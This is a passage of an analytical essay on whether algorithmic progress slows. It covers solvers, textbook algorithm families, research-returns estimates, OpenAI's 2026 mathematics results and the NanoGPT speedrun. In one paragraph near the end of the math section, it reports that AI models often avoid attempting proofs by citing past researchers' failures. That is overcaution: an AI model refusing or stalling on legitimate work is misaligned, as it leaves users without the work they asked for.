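These results could change in either direction with scale. Patel and Han suspect that testing small models understated the gains from newer recipes, many of which mainly made larger training runs possible. But careful data selection may help small models more than large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which filtering data helped at low compute but became harmful with enough compute. It also cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts models gave gains of 7-fold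 and 20-fold, which increased with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain.

Keeping the target fixed also excludes growth in problem size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 with the cost of matching it seven years later. The cost fell from about $43,000 to $73, or roughly 600-fold. The essay attributes about 6-fold of this to cheaper hardware, a rough guess that leaves about 100-fold for better algorithms, code and data. That 100-fold gain amounts to one doubling about every 13 months.

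### What would happen if compute stopped growing

Part of the measured trend in efficiency comes from applying the same algorithms to larger training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which researchers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing more. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025 because training runs are larger, the usual method counts this as a further tenfold improvement in algorithms.

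The choice of baseline can even determine whether there is a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It stays constant relative to ordinary transformers because, under the paper's assumptions, the advantage over them is always twofold.

Using an earlier version of the paper, whose figures were higher, Forethought estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, doubling about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, which can happen only once.

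If the largest training runs stopped growing, measured efficiency gains would therefore slow even if researchers kept inventing at the same rate. The curve would flatten as it does under saturation, but the cause would not be an exhausted method or falling effort, and the field need not be near any limit. To detect this, researchers would have to compare new and old algorithms at several fixed levels of compute and check whether the gains at each level had also slowed.

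Small experiments can lead researchers to make the opposite mistake and miss real progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new method could perform worse than the old one at small scale but better at large scale. This is the same problem as testing an algorithm below its crossover size, so a shortage of compute could prevent researchers from discovering improvements as well as from benefiting from them.

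Forethought draws two conflicting conclusions about a period in which AI systems do the research on a fixed amount of compute. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the headline figures, which is a reason to expect slower progress then. But if larger training runs make different improvements possible, progress at small scale is weak evidence of how many improvements remain to be found at a much larger one.

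## Whether progress fades smoothly or comes in steps

Two broad surveys of algorithmic progress found very different patterns. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found mostly small gains that form a fairly smooth line over a few years, while Sherry and Thompson found large gains separated by long gaps. A smooth decline might be a sign that a field is nearly finished, but a field that progresses in steps looks finished during each gap even though more gains follow.

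### Six fields with benchmarks

Grace's 2013 study used existing records, such as competition results and rating lists. SAT solvers improved by 5–15% a year, and some mixed-integer programming solvers roughly doubled in speed each year. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, and Go programs gained about one stone of handicap. The largest number anyone had factored grew by 5.5 digits a year, though the computing time behind each record also rose about ten-thousand-fold. In machine learning, gains in percentage accuracy were shrinking steeply. Overall, algorithms contributed 50–100% as much to progress as hardware did.

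That last estimate is rough. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats it "with low confidence" and has not updated it since 2013. Grace also warned that the problems people report on may be the ones with unusually fast progress.

Even these curves had jumps and flat stretches. Chess programs' ratings leapt in 2008, and some versions of a mixed-integer solver improved it more than five times as much as others. In a yearly Go contest against strong young players, the handicap that programs needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and, at another point, stayed the same for three years.

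### 113 families of textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson took their problems from 57 textbooks in 11 subfields and traced each problem's history through more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, one per problem, so merge sort and bubble sort both belong to the comparison sorting family. A new algorithm counted as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case order of growth. The average family had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements on its first algorithm.

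Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. At the other extreme, 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because an algorithm with polynomial running time replaced an exponential one. The rates depend heavily on input size:

| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
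| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

An earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, which covered 128 algorithm families, had the same medians. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time, and that share fell in later decades.

These yearly rates can make a single burst of progress look like a trend. One example is the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the run of neighbouring numbers with the largest sum in a list. In the list 3, −5, 4, 1, −2, 6, the best run is the last four numbers, which add up to 9. When Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977, the obvious method took n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years, new algorithms reduced this to n² and then n log n steps.

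In 1982 Kadane found a method that needs only one pass through the list. At each number, it calculates the best sum of a run that ends there, starting a new run whenever the previous sum is negative. This takes on the order of n steps for a list of n numbers, and no algorithm can have a lower order of growth, because every algorithm has to read the whole list. For a million numbers, the speedup since 1977 is a factor of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. That averages 93% a year over the 42 years to 2019, but there was no improvement in the last 37.

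### Why whole programs improve more smoothly

The surveys disagree partly because they count different things. Sherry and Thompson don't count a change from one exponential running time to another as an effective gain, so by their rules SAT solvers have made no progress. Their rules also exclude the large gains in sorting speed that came from better use of caches and vector instructions.

Benchmarks also average over many problems, which smooths out jumps on individual ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, and each year each problem has a one-in-ten chance of becoming ten times faster to solve. Any single problem gets no faster to solve in nine years out of ten. The average speedup across the benchmark (the geometric mean) is about 26% a year, and in three years out of four it is between 17% and 35%.

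Grace's data contain such jumps. One formula took SAT solvers 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, though the hardware may have changed too. In a separate test on nine formulas, five successive solvers from 1994 to 2008 solved 2, 4, 6, 7 and 7 within the time limit. The count rises fairly smoothly even though most of these formulas went from unsolved to solved in a single step. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a similar example from optimisation solvers. Over 20 years, the time needed to solve 62% of the problems in one benchmark fell from more than 24 hours each to an average of 104 seconds.

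Averaging hides jumps on individual problems only if they happen at different times. When one idea helps most of the problems at once, as preprocessing did for SAT solvers around 2006, the average jumps too.

Programs also improve through many small changes, such as those Stockfish's volunteers test, but the known order of growth improves only when someone proves that a new algorithm has a lower one.

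Researchers have had the same debate about technology in general. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets. A model in which performance improves in irregular steps, with waits between them, predicted better than smooth curves. Technologies that had already improved many times tended to improve in small, frequent steps, while those with long waits continued to improve in large ones. The study did not cover algorithms, but solvers and orders of growth differ in much the same way, with solvers improving in small, frequent steps and orders of growth in large, rare ones.

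### Three shapes

| Record | Shape | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming solvers | Steady slowing | Yearly speedups have probably shrunk since developers used up a backlog of theory in the 1990s. |
| SAT solvers | Steady slowing, on old instances only | Progress has nearly stopped on the 2004 instances but not on the 2022 ones. |
| Chess engines | Steady slowing, in ratings only | Draws hold down rating gains, while efficiency gains show no slowdown. |
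| Text compression | Steady slowing, then a partial recovery | Yearly gains fell from 13% to 0.5%, then rose above 2%. |
| Operation count of the Fourier transform | Steady slowing | Three successive records cut the constant factor by 20%, 5.6% and 0.7%. |
| Linear programming solvers | Long plateau, then jump | The standard methods barely improved for a decade after 2004, and then a different method took off on graphics processors. |
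| Matrix multiplication exponent | Long plateau, then jump | The upper bound fell by 0.004 in 36 years and by 0.12 in autumn 2026. |
| Order of growth of Fourier transforms and integer multiplication | Long plateau, then jump | No improvement since 1971 had saved a fixed power of log n until October 2026. |
| 3SUM, all-pairs shortest paths and 3-SAT | Long plateau, then jump | Decades of work had failed to lower the first two exponents or make the third problem subexponential. |
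| Comparison sorting | Jump, then quick exhaustion | Merge sort, one of the earliest computer algorithms, already matched the lower bound's order of growth. |
| Multigrid | Jump, then quick exhaustion | It reached order n, the time needed to write down the answer. |
| Maximum subarray | Jump, then quick exhaustion | Three improvements in five years reached order n, the time needed to read the list. |

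The pattern of progress on a problem can change. In August 2026, anyone sorting these cases would have classed the matrix multiplication exponent as steadily slowing, and many specialists would have classed Fourier transforms and integer multiplication as exhausted. The matrix multiplication exponent is now exhausted too, because in November OpenAI proved a lower bound that matches the new upper bound of 9/4, so the exponent cannot be lowered further.

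The three cases where improvements ran out quickly also have matching lower bounds. Such a bound rules out faster algorithms only within its model of computation, and the new algorithms for 3SUM and the Fourier transform got around similar bounds.

### How much of the slowdown comes from finished problems

Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, collected lower bounds for Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families to find out whether researchers had already found optimal algorithms for many of the problems. The best algorithm had the optimal order of growth in 64% of families, and another 15% were close. By Liu's count, the share of families that improved fell from 33% in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s.

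The 64% figure is probably too high. It includes NP-hard problems, whose exponential running times may still improve. About 15% of the lower bounds also depend on unproved conjectures, and one of them, the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, has since turned out to be false. Edit distance therefore no longer counts as finished. Liu also listed an n² bound for maximum flow under the same hypothesis, but the 2022 algorithm takes almost linear time, so that bound must apply to a harder version of the problem. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the optimal share at around half.

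Finished problems explain only part of the slowdown. If between 50% and 64% of the families could not improve, the 7% that did improve in the 2010s were about 14–19% of those that could. In the 1970s, that share was at least 33%, since some families were already finished by then. The share of unfinished families that improved therefore fell by at least 40%.

These figures also leave out approximate algorithms. Li and colleagues describe progress in waves: exact algorithms for single processors peaked in the 1970s and parallel algorithms in the 1980s, while approximate ones are still growing. Most of the 118 problems they studied have gained nothing from approximation, but it has improved the order of growth for about a fifth. An exact solution to one travelling salesman problem with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate algorithm can find a tour of 100,000 stops in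 minutes, and that tour will be at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

### Adding up S-shaped curves

A method often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limit. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, notes that a large S-shaped curve can consist of a series of smaller ones. A field's overall trend can therefore stay smooth even as each of its methods reaches its limit.

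Suppose a field has three methods, A, B and C, and their speedups multiply. Each eventually doubles the speed of programs ten times, which makes them about a thousand times faster. The number of doublings a method has contributed by year t is

10 / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/3))

where m is the year in which the method reaches half its total. For A, B and C, m is 10, 20 and 30. In one scenario, C is the last method. In the other, a method D follows, with m = 40. The table gives the doublings gained in each five-year period.

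| Years | A | B | C | Total if C is the last | Total if D follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 15–20 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 20–25 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 25–30 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 30–35 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 35–40 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.7 |

Progress on method A slows by almost two-thirds between the first two periods, while the field as a whole speeds up slightly. Someone who followed only method A would wrongly conclude that the field was nearly finished. Following only the total could also mislead them into expecting progress to continue, because the steady growth from year 10 to year 30 gives almost no warning of the collapse that comes if C is the last method.

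In year 25, programs in the two scenarios differ in speed by less than 5%, which could easily be lost in benchmark noise. By year 40, the difference is 32-fold. The early difference exists only because the formula gives D small gains long before its midpoint. A real method contributes nothing until someone invents it, so the two records would be identical up to that point.

More precise data could at best reveal the ceilings of methods already in use, and these are hard to estimate while a method is far below its ceiling. John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) reports that fitting the curve to points from before its midpoint can fail completely or give wide margins of error.

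Forecasts of AI capabilities have run into the same difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a team from Wharton that fitted several curves to AI capability data in early 2026 and predicted that progress would level off. The next model released was above the predicted curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models.

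Earlier breakthroughs can suggest that another will come, but their dates are a poor guide to when. Matrix multiplication had major new ideas in 1969, 1979, 1981 and 1986. A forecaster using that record in 1990 might have expected another within about a decade, but the next idea to lower the exponent substantially came in 2026.

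## Whether stalled fields ran out of ideas or of researchers

Progress in a field can slow because ideas become harder to find or because researchers leave. The dates of breakthroughs alone cannot show which happened, because they don't record how hard people were looking.

### One curve, two causes

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that separates the two causes. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

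growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is efficiency, I is research effort per year and θ sets the overall pace. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The returns parameter, r, is λ/β. When effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as effort does.

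Suppose two fields both start with 80 researchers, with λ = 1 and θ = 1/80. In the first, β is 1 and everyone stays. In the second, β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find, but researchers keep leaving.

| Year | Efficiency in both fields | Researchers in the first field | Researchers in the second field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| 7 | 8 | 80 | 10 |
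| 15 | 16 | 80 | 5 |

Although the two efficiency curves are identical, the four doublings take 80, 160, 320 and 640 researcher-years in the first field and about 55 each in the second. If the second field got its 80 researchers back in year 15, its next doubling would take about eight months, compared with 16 years in the first field.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an output by the number of researchers behind it, and found that it was falling in almost every case they examined. For example, the density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

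Research productivity can fall even when r is high. The number of chip researchers doubled about every ten years while density doubled every two, which implies an r of about 5. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about 0.32, so doubling cumulative research would raise productivity by about 25%. Epoch AI repeated the calculation and got a lower median, 0.25.

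Epoch AI's estimates for software are higher:

| Field | Measure of effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| SAT solvers | Number of different authors | Median above 1, but not significantly |
| Linear programming | Number of different authors | Median above 1, but not significantly |
| Computer vision and reinforcement learning | Number of different authors | Medians above 1, but not significantly |

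Stockfish has by far the best data, because its developers record every test and estimate the rating gain from each improvement. Even so, the standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12, which includes the threshold of 1.

The estimate also depends on how long the games last. Stockfish 17 was more efficient than Stockfish 14 by about 2.6 doublings in 10-second games and about 4 in 60-second games, although the same research produced both gains. An estimate of r for this period based on the longer games would therefore be about 55% higher.

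The other estimates are much weaker. Each combines broad starting assumptions with a single average growth rate. The rate for SAT solvers comes from Fichte and colleagues' experiment with old and new machines, which Biere and colleagues dispute. The rate for linear programming comes from Koch and colleagues, whose speedups leave out problems that the old solvers could not finish.

### Why counting authors is a poor measure of effort

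Researchers often can't be sure whose work to count as research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that effort on chess engines could include only the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base. If efficiency doubles every two years, r is 0.5 when calculated from a narrow group that doubles every year, but 2 when calculated from a broad group that doubles every four years.

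Author counts can also miss the work that mattered most. A count of authors in linear programming omits the engineers who designed the graphics processors behind the field's recent gains, as well as developers at solver companies who never publish. Bloom and colleagues ran into the same problem and left out the falling price of artificial light because they could not add up all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to it.

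A useful measure of effort should at least predict progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure passes this test. This means that the data are too poor to show how much research helps, not that research is useless.

Anson Ho, one of the three, later criticised such estimates with Parker Whitfill. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* argues that researchers also need computing power for experiments. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research and researchers one-third, doubling the number of researchers alone raises effective effort by only 26%. The returns to adding researchers are then a third of what they would be if computing power grew as well.

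### Families that had nothing left to gain

Lower bounds avoid the problem of measuring effort, because no number of researchers can improve an order of growth that is already optimal.

In Liu's study of 113 algorithm families, 50 had a polynomial running time that matched the lower bound. For 32 of these, the running time and the bound were both linear, and the bound usually holds because an algorithm has to read its input. Counting only these 50 families as finished gives about 44%, compared with 64% when NP-hard problems are included. Even 44% is probably too high for algorithms in general, since textbooks favour well-studied problems.

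Sometimes the proof of optimality came long after progress had ended. For example, matrix chain multiplication is the problem of finding the order of multiplying a series of matrices that takes the least computation. Its best running time fell from n³ to n log n in the early 1980s and then stayed there, but a matching lower bound followed only in the 1990s. In between, nobody could have told from the record whether the algorithm was already optimal or researchers had stopped trying to improve it.

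Another 32 families with polynomial running times still had a gap between the best algorithm and the lower bound. At least four of the unfinished problems on Liu's list improved in October 2026: matrix multiplication, integer multiplication, all-pairs shortest paths and maximum matching, which is the problem of pairing up as many linked nodes in a network as possible. Only about eight families improved in all of the 2010s. Two of the four gains are tiny, but the four together show that at least some of the unfinished problems had stalled for reasons other than a limit.

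### A sudden increase in effort

In the example of the two fields, bringing researchers back shows why progress slowed. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was close to such a test, although it covered open problems from all of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI presented 63% of these results as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems attempted, and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

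The effort per problem was small. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, the company's most computation-heavy service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. These figures cover only the successes. If failed attempts took equally long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computation for each result it published.

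Hundreds of problems had therefore stalled even though a solution was within reach. More effort led to faster algorithms in some cases and to proofs of real limits in others. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists faster algorithms from the release alongside proofs that presumed limits are real, such as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Another result concerns how many fewer questions a quantum computer needs than an ordinary one to compute certain functions. Researchers knew that the largest possible advantage was between a third and a fourth power, and OpenAI's model showed that it comes close to the fourth.

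The 91% of problems without a published result are much harder to interpret, because a few hours of failed work is little evidence of a limit. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computation to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Some of the October failures might also be solved with that much computation.

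The success rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, so neither figure can represent open problems in general. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a more transparent test, in which every AI system gets the same 68 problems and, by default, a budget of $300 per problem. Repeating such a test with several budgets would show how quickly the returns to extra effort fall. OpenAI's figures cannot show this because they are overall success rates, not broken down by effort.

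A further difficulty is that OpenAI's model differs from earlier researchers in ability as well as in hours worked. If the field had lacked only effort, the solutions should mostly use ideas that were already available. Xie examined 38 of the most prominent results and found that some did and others did not. The proof that settles a well-known question about an infinite group called Thompson's group F applies a theorem from 1983, which had been available for more than 40 years. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that the conjecture's proof relies on a completely new construction. More hours of ordinary work might have produced the first proof much earlier, but there is less reason to think so for the second.

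### Problems that people avoided

Some solvable problems may stay open because they get too little effort. When an OpenAI model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about covering networks with loops, the proof turned out to be short. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The problem then stays open, which strengthens its reputation.

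Belief in a conjecture can also direct effort toward proving it when it is false. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that a carefully spaced grid is close to the best way to place points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Most experts agreed and spent more time trying to prove it than to disprove it. In 2026 an OpenAI model used existing tools to find a better arrangement. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard argues in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the experts who analysed the solution would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. She said this after seeing the answer, when any search looks easier. But 78 of the 372 results in the October release were also counterexamples, so the unit distance problem was not an isolated case.

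Matrix multiplication faced both obstacles. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Anyone who shared that view had no reason to try to prove a lower bound above 2. Aaronson saw no strong argument that the exponent was 2, but he expected proving a higher bound to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

Attention can restart progress without a more capable AI model. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Erdős. Quanta Magazine reports that as the site's audience grew, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of them had been solved years earlier and appeared stalled only because people had overlooked the published proofs.

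A problem's reputation can also keep AI models from attempting it. Mathematicians told Scientific American that models often try to avoid attempting a proof by citing the failures of earlier researchers. OpenAI's prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture therefore included instructions not to dismiss the problem because it was unsolved, and to work for at least eight hours before giving up.

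## Whether machine learning efficiency should follow these curves

Developers can now train a machine learning model to a given level of performance with far less computation than they needed a few years ago. If machine learning behaves like the older fields, these gains should eventually slow. But the field's record is short, and recent estimates of the yearly gain range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, partly because the estimates hold different things fixed.

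### Catching up with earlier models

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed 231 language models and estimated a halving time of about 8 months.

Most newer studies measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what a leading model has already done. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the best models anyone can build. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examines both by looking for later models that match an earlier leading model with less compute, and for later models that beat it with about the same compute.

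Other studies make different comparisons. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks only the training run that has used the least compute yet to reach each level of capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, keeps model size and training data fixed.

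| Study | What gets cheaper | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training to a given loss | about 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given capability score | 6 times |
| MIRI | Training to a given capability score, cheapest models only | 60 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model with a given score | 3 times |
| Gundlach | Training with fixed model size and data | 1.6 times |

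MIRI's figure is a weighted average of separate trends for each capability level, and a few extreme trends raise it. Epoch AI reports a median trend of 16-fold a year and one trend of 30,000-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote that analysis, gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. His guess also covers training after the initial phase on text.

Catching up is easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the earlier model BERT for about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so a 60-fold fall in the compute needed to catch up does not mean that the leaders' algorithms improve 60-fold a year.

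These studies are too imprecise to show whether progress is slowing. With updated data, the 95% interval for the oldest language model estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, which includes every rate in the table.

The cost of matching GPT-2 is a better test, and it suggests acceleration. The cost was about $43,000 in 2019. Gundlach gives $672 for a replication in 2024, and Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's figure of $73 for January 2026. The cost therefore fell about 2.3-fold a year at first and at least 3-fold a year afterwards, even though falling hardware prices contributed about 10-fold to the first drop and little to the second. But the two later runs matched GPT-2 on different tests, and three data points are weak evidence of a trend.

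### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is the closest thing machine learning has to a mature benchmark. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text it has not seen, using eight Nvidia H100 processors, in as little time as possible (Jordan 2024, *Modded-NanoGPT*). The target and hardware stay the same, and the records are public.

A loss of 3.28 equals 4.73 bits per token (a word or part of a word). The speedrun therefore resembles a text compression contest in which entrants race to reach a fixed compressed size, except that this size doesn't include the model.

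The later times below come from *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). The second row's first time is slightly longer than the first row's last because the timing rules changed and the software was updated.

| Records | Period | Training time | Speedup | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 21 | May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 176 seconds | 15 times | 13% |
| 22 to 82 | February 2025 to April 2026 | 181 to 81 seconds | 2.2 times | 1.3% |
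| Next nine | After April 2026 | 81 to 68 seconds | 1.2 times | 2.0% |
| Next one | By October 2026 | 68 to 40 seconds | 1.7 times | 41% |
| N-gram hints | October 2026 | 40 to 6.7 seconds | 6 times | 83% |

Most of the early gain came from learning more from each token. The baseline trained on 10 billion tokens, and the January 2025 recipe needed only 0.73 billion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the first 20 records mainly imported or adapted published techniques. The exception was Muon, a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training). Solver developers had a similar burst of progress in the late 1990s, when CPLEX 6.5 drew on decades of unused theory.

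The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025. One commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled the impression that the contest had saturated. The time then fell by another fifth in three months.

METR (2026) estimated how much work these gains had taken. A 1% speedup cost about $200 in labour before roughly the 19th record and about $2,500 (16 hours) after it. The cost then stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If the contest had been close to its limit, each further 1% should have cost more. But METR doubts that the cost would stay stable over a wider range. The estimate also relies on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates from the code, and the model's estimates agreed only weakly with the contributors' own figures.

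Up to April 2026, no record after the 19th had cut the time by more than about 8%. The two large cuts followed within about six months. Together with the nine smaller records before them, they made training 12 times faster, close to the 15-fold speedup of the contest's first eight months.

The largest cut came from using the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle. While the H100s train the model, the CPUs build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in a large body of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Brunborg gives examples of passages, some from *Moby-Dick*, that appear only one to five times in the text used to build the table. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on these passages, while the record model's loss is below 0.2. Most of the gain, however, comes from ordinary phrases.

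For decades, text compressors have counted what follows each context. The jump therefore resembles the one in linear programming, where developers had passed over an old method until they ran it on graphics processors.

How much of the sixfold cut counts as algorithmic progress is debatable. The hint table draws on 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the January 2025 recipe trained on, so part of the gain comes from more data. The contest's early rules forbade any change to the stream of training tokens, and a separate table goes against at least the spirit of that rule. Even without this record, training became twice as fast between April and October 2026. That pace is slightly quicker than in the previous nine months, when training became 2.2 times as fast.

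### The floor under the loss

Researchers often describe how a family of models improves with a scaling law,

L = E + a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants. The irreducible term, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is an estimate of the entropy of the text, and more compute cannot take these models below it.

E does not set a minimum on the compute needed to reach a loss above it, though. Solving the equation for C gives

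C = (a / (L − E))^(1/b)

A better algorithm can reduce C by lowering a or raising b. For example, suppose E is 1.9 and b is 0.1. If a new method lowers a by 10%, the compute needed for a given loss falls to 0.9^(1/0.1), or about 35%, of what it was. This proportional reduction is the same whether the target loss is 3.0 or 2.0.

With compute fixed, the same method would lower a loss of 3.0 by 0.11 but a loss of 2.0 by only 0.01. A chart of loss would therefore flatten even if researchers kept finding savings of this size. Draws similarly flattened chess ratings while efficiency kept rising.

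The floor, E, is uncertain because researchers estimate it by extrapolating from models whose loss is well above it. A different kind of model could also have a different floor, in which case E would depend on the method as well as the text.

Some minimum amount of compute must exist for any target, but nobody has proved a useful lower bound. Researchers can, however, calculate the minimum time for a given recipe. The January 2025 speedrun recipe has about 124 million parameters and trains on 0.73 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Eight H100s, each performing at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need at least 34 seconds.

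Better code alone could thus have made that recipe only about five times faster. The 34-second minimum was a rough method barrier. The October 2026 record takes a fifth of that time, which is possible because it uses a different recipe.

### Reasons to expect a slowdown

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that code tuning always reaches a ceiling, because a processor cannot be more than 100% busy and a number cannot take up less than one bit. The essay also estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. That is close to the 23% a year that mixed-integer solvers gained between 2001 and 2020, and far below the headline rates for AI.

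The speedrun suggests that code tuning could add little even at the start, when the baseline code was already well optimised. Gundlach estimates that faster code, as opposed to fewer operations, contributed only a factor of about 1.1 to the gain between 2024 and early 2026. This figure is approximate because it relies on AI-assisted estimates of each record's operations.

AI systems working on the contest have also found mostly small gains. According to *Aster* (2026), the first three to set records improved the time by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. METR started six models from a March 2026 record and spent up to $10,000 on each run. The two best achieved real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, but the contest's maintainer would have rejected some of their changes as too brittle. On a related track that counts training steps, Prime Intellect found large differences between newer models but no fundamentally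 new method.

These results are good evidence that the existing recipes had few easy improvements left, but poor evidence that the task itself was near its limit. The improvements people made to the record over the same period were about as small, and a sixfold gain came a few months later. AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication had been misleading in the same way, because its tiny gains reflected the limits of the laser method.

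A sceptic could fairly reply that the speedrun's jump used up another one-off opportunity, since idle processors and an unused body of text can be exploited only once, like CPLEX's backlog of theory. But one-off gains imply a slowdown only if such opportunities are becoming rarer, and the speedrun's history is too short to show that.

### Where the comparison with older fields is weak

Sorting programs do the same job today as in 1960, but AI developers keep changing what they want models to do. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes an analysis that found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Measuring progress by GPT-2's training loss would not have revealed this gain. Epoch AI points out that existing estimates largely miss improvements made after initial training, because developers publish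 little about the compute they use at that stage.

New tasks do not remove the limits on old ones. SAT solvers have nearly stopped improving on the 2004 competition instances while still improving on those from 2022. Machine learning could likewise run out of ways to reduce the compute needed to match GPT-2 and still progress quickly on software engineering. The newer tasks matter more for forecasting what AI systems can do, but they are irrelevant to claims about a fixed task on fixed hardware.

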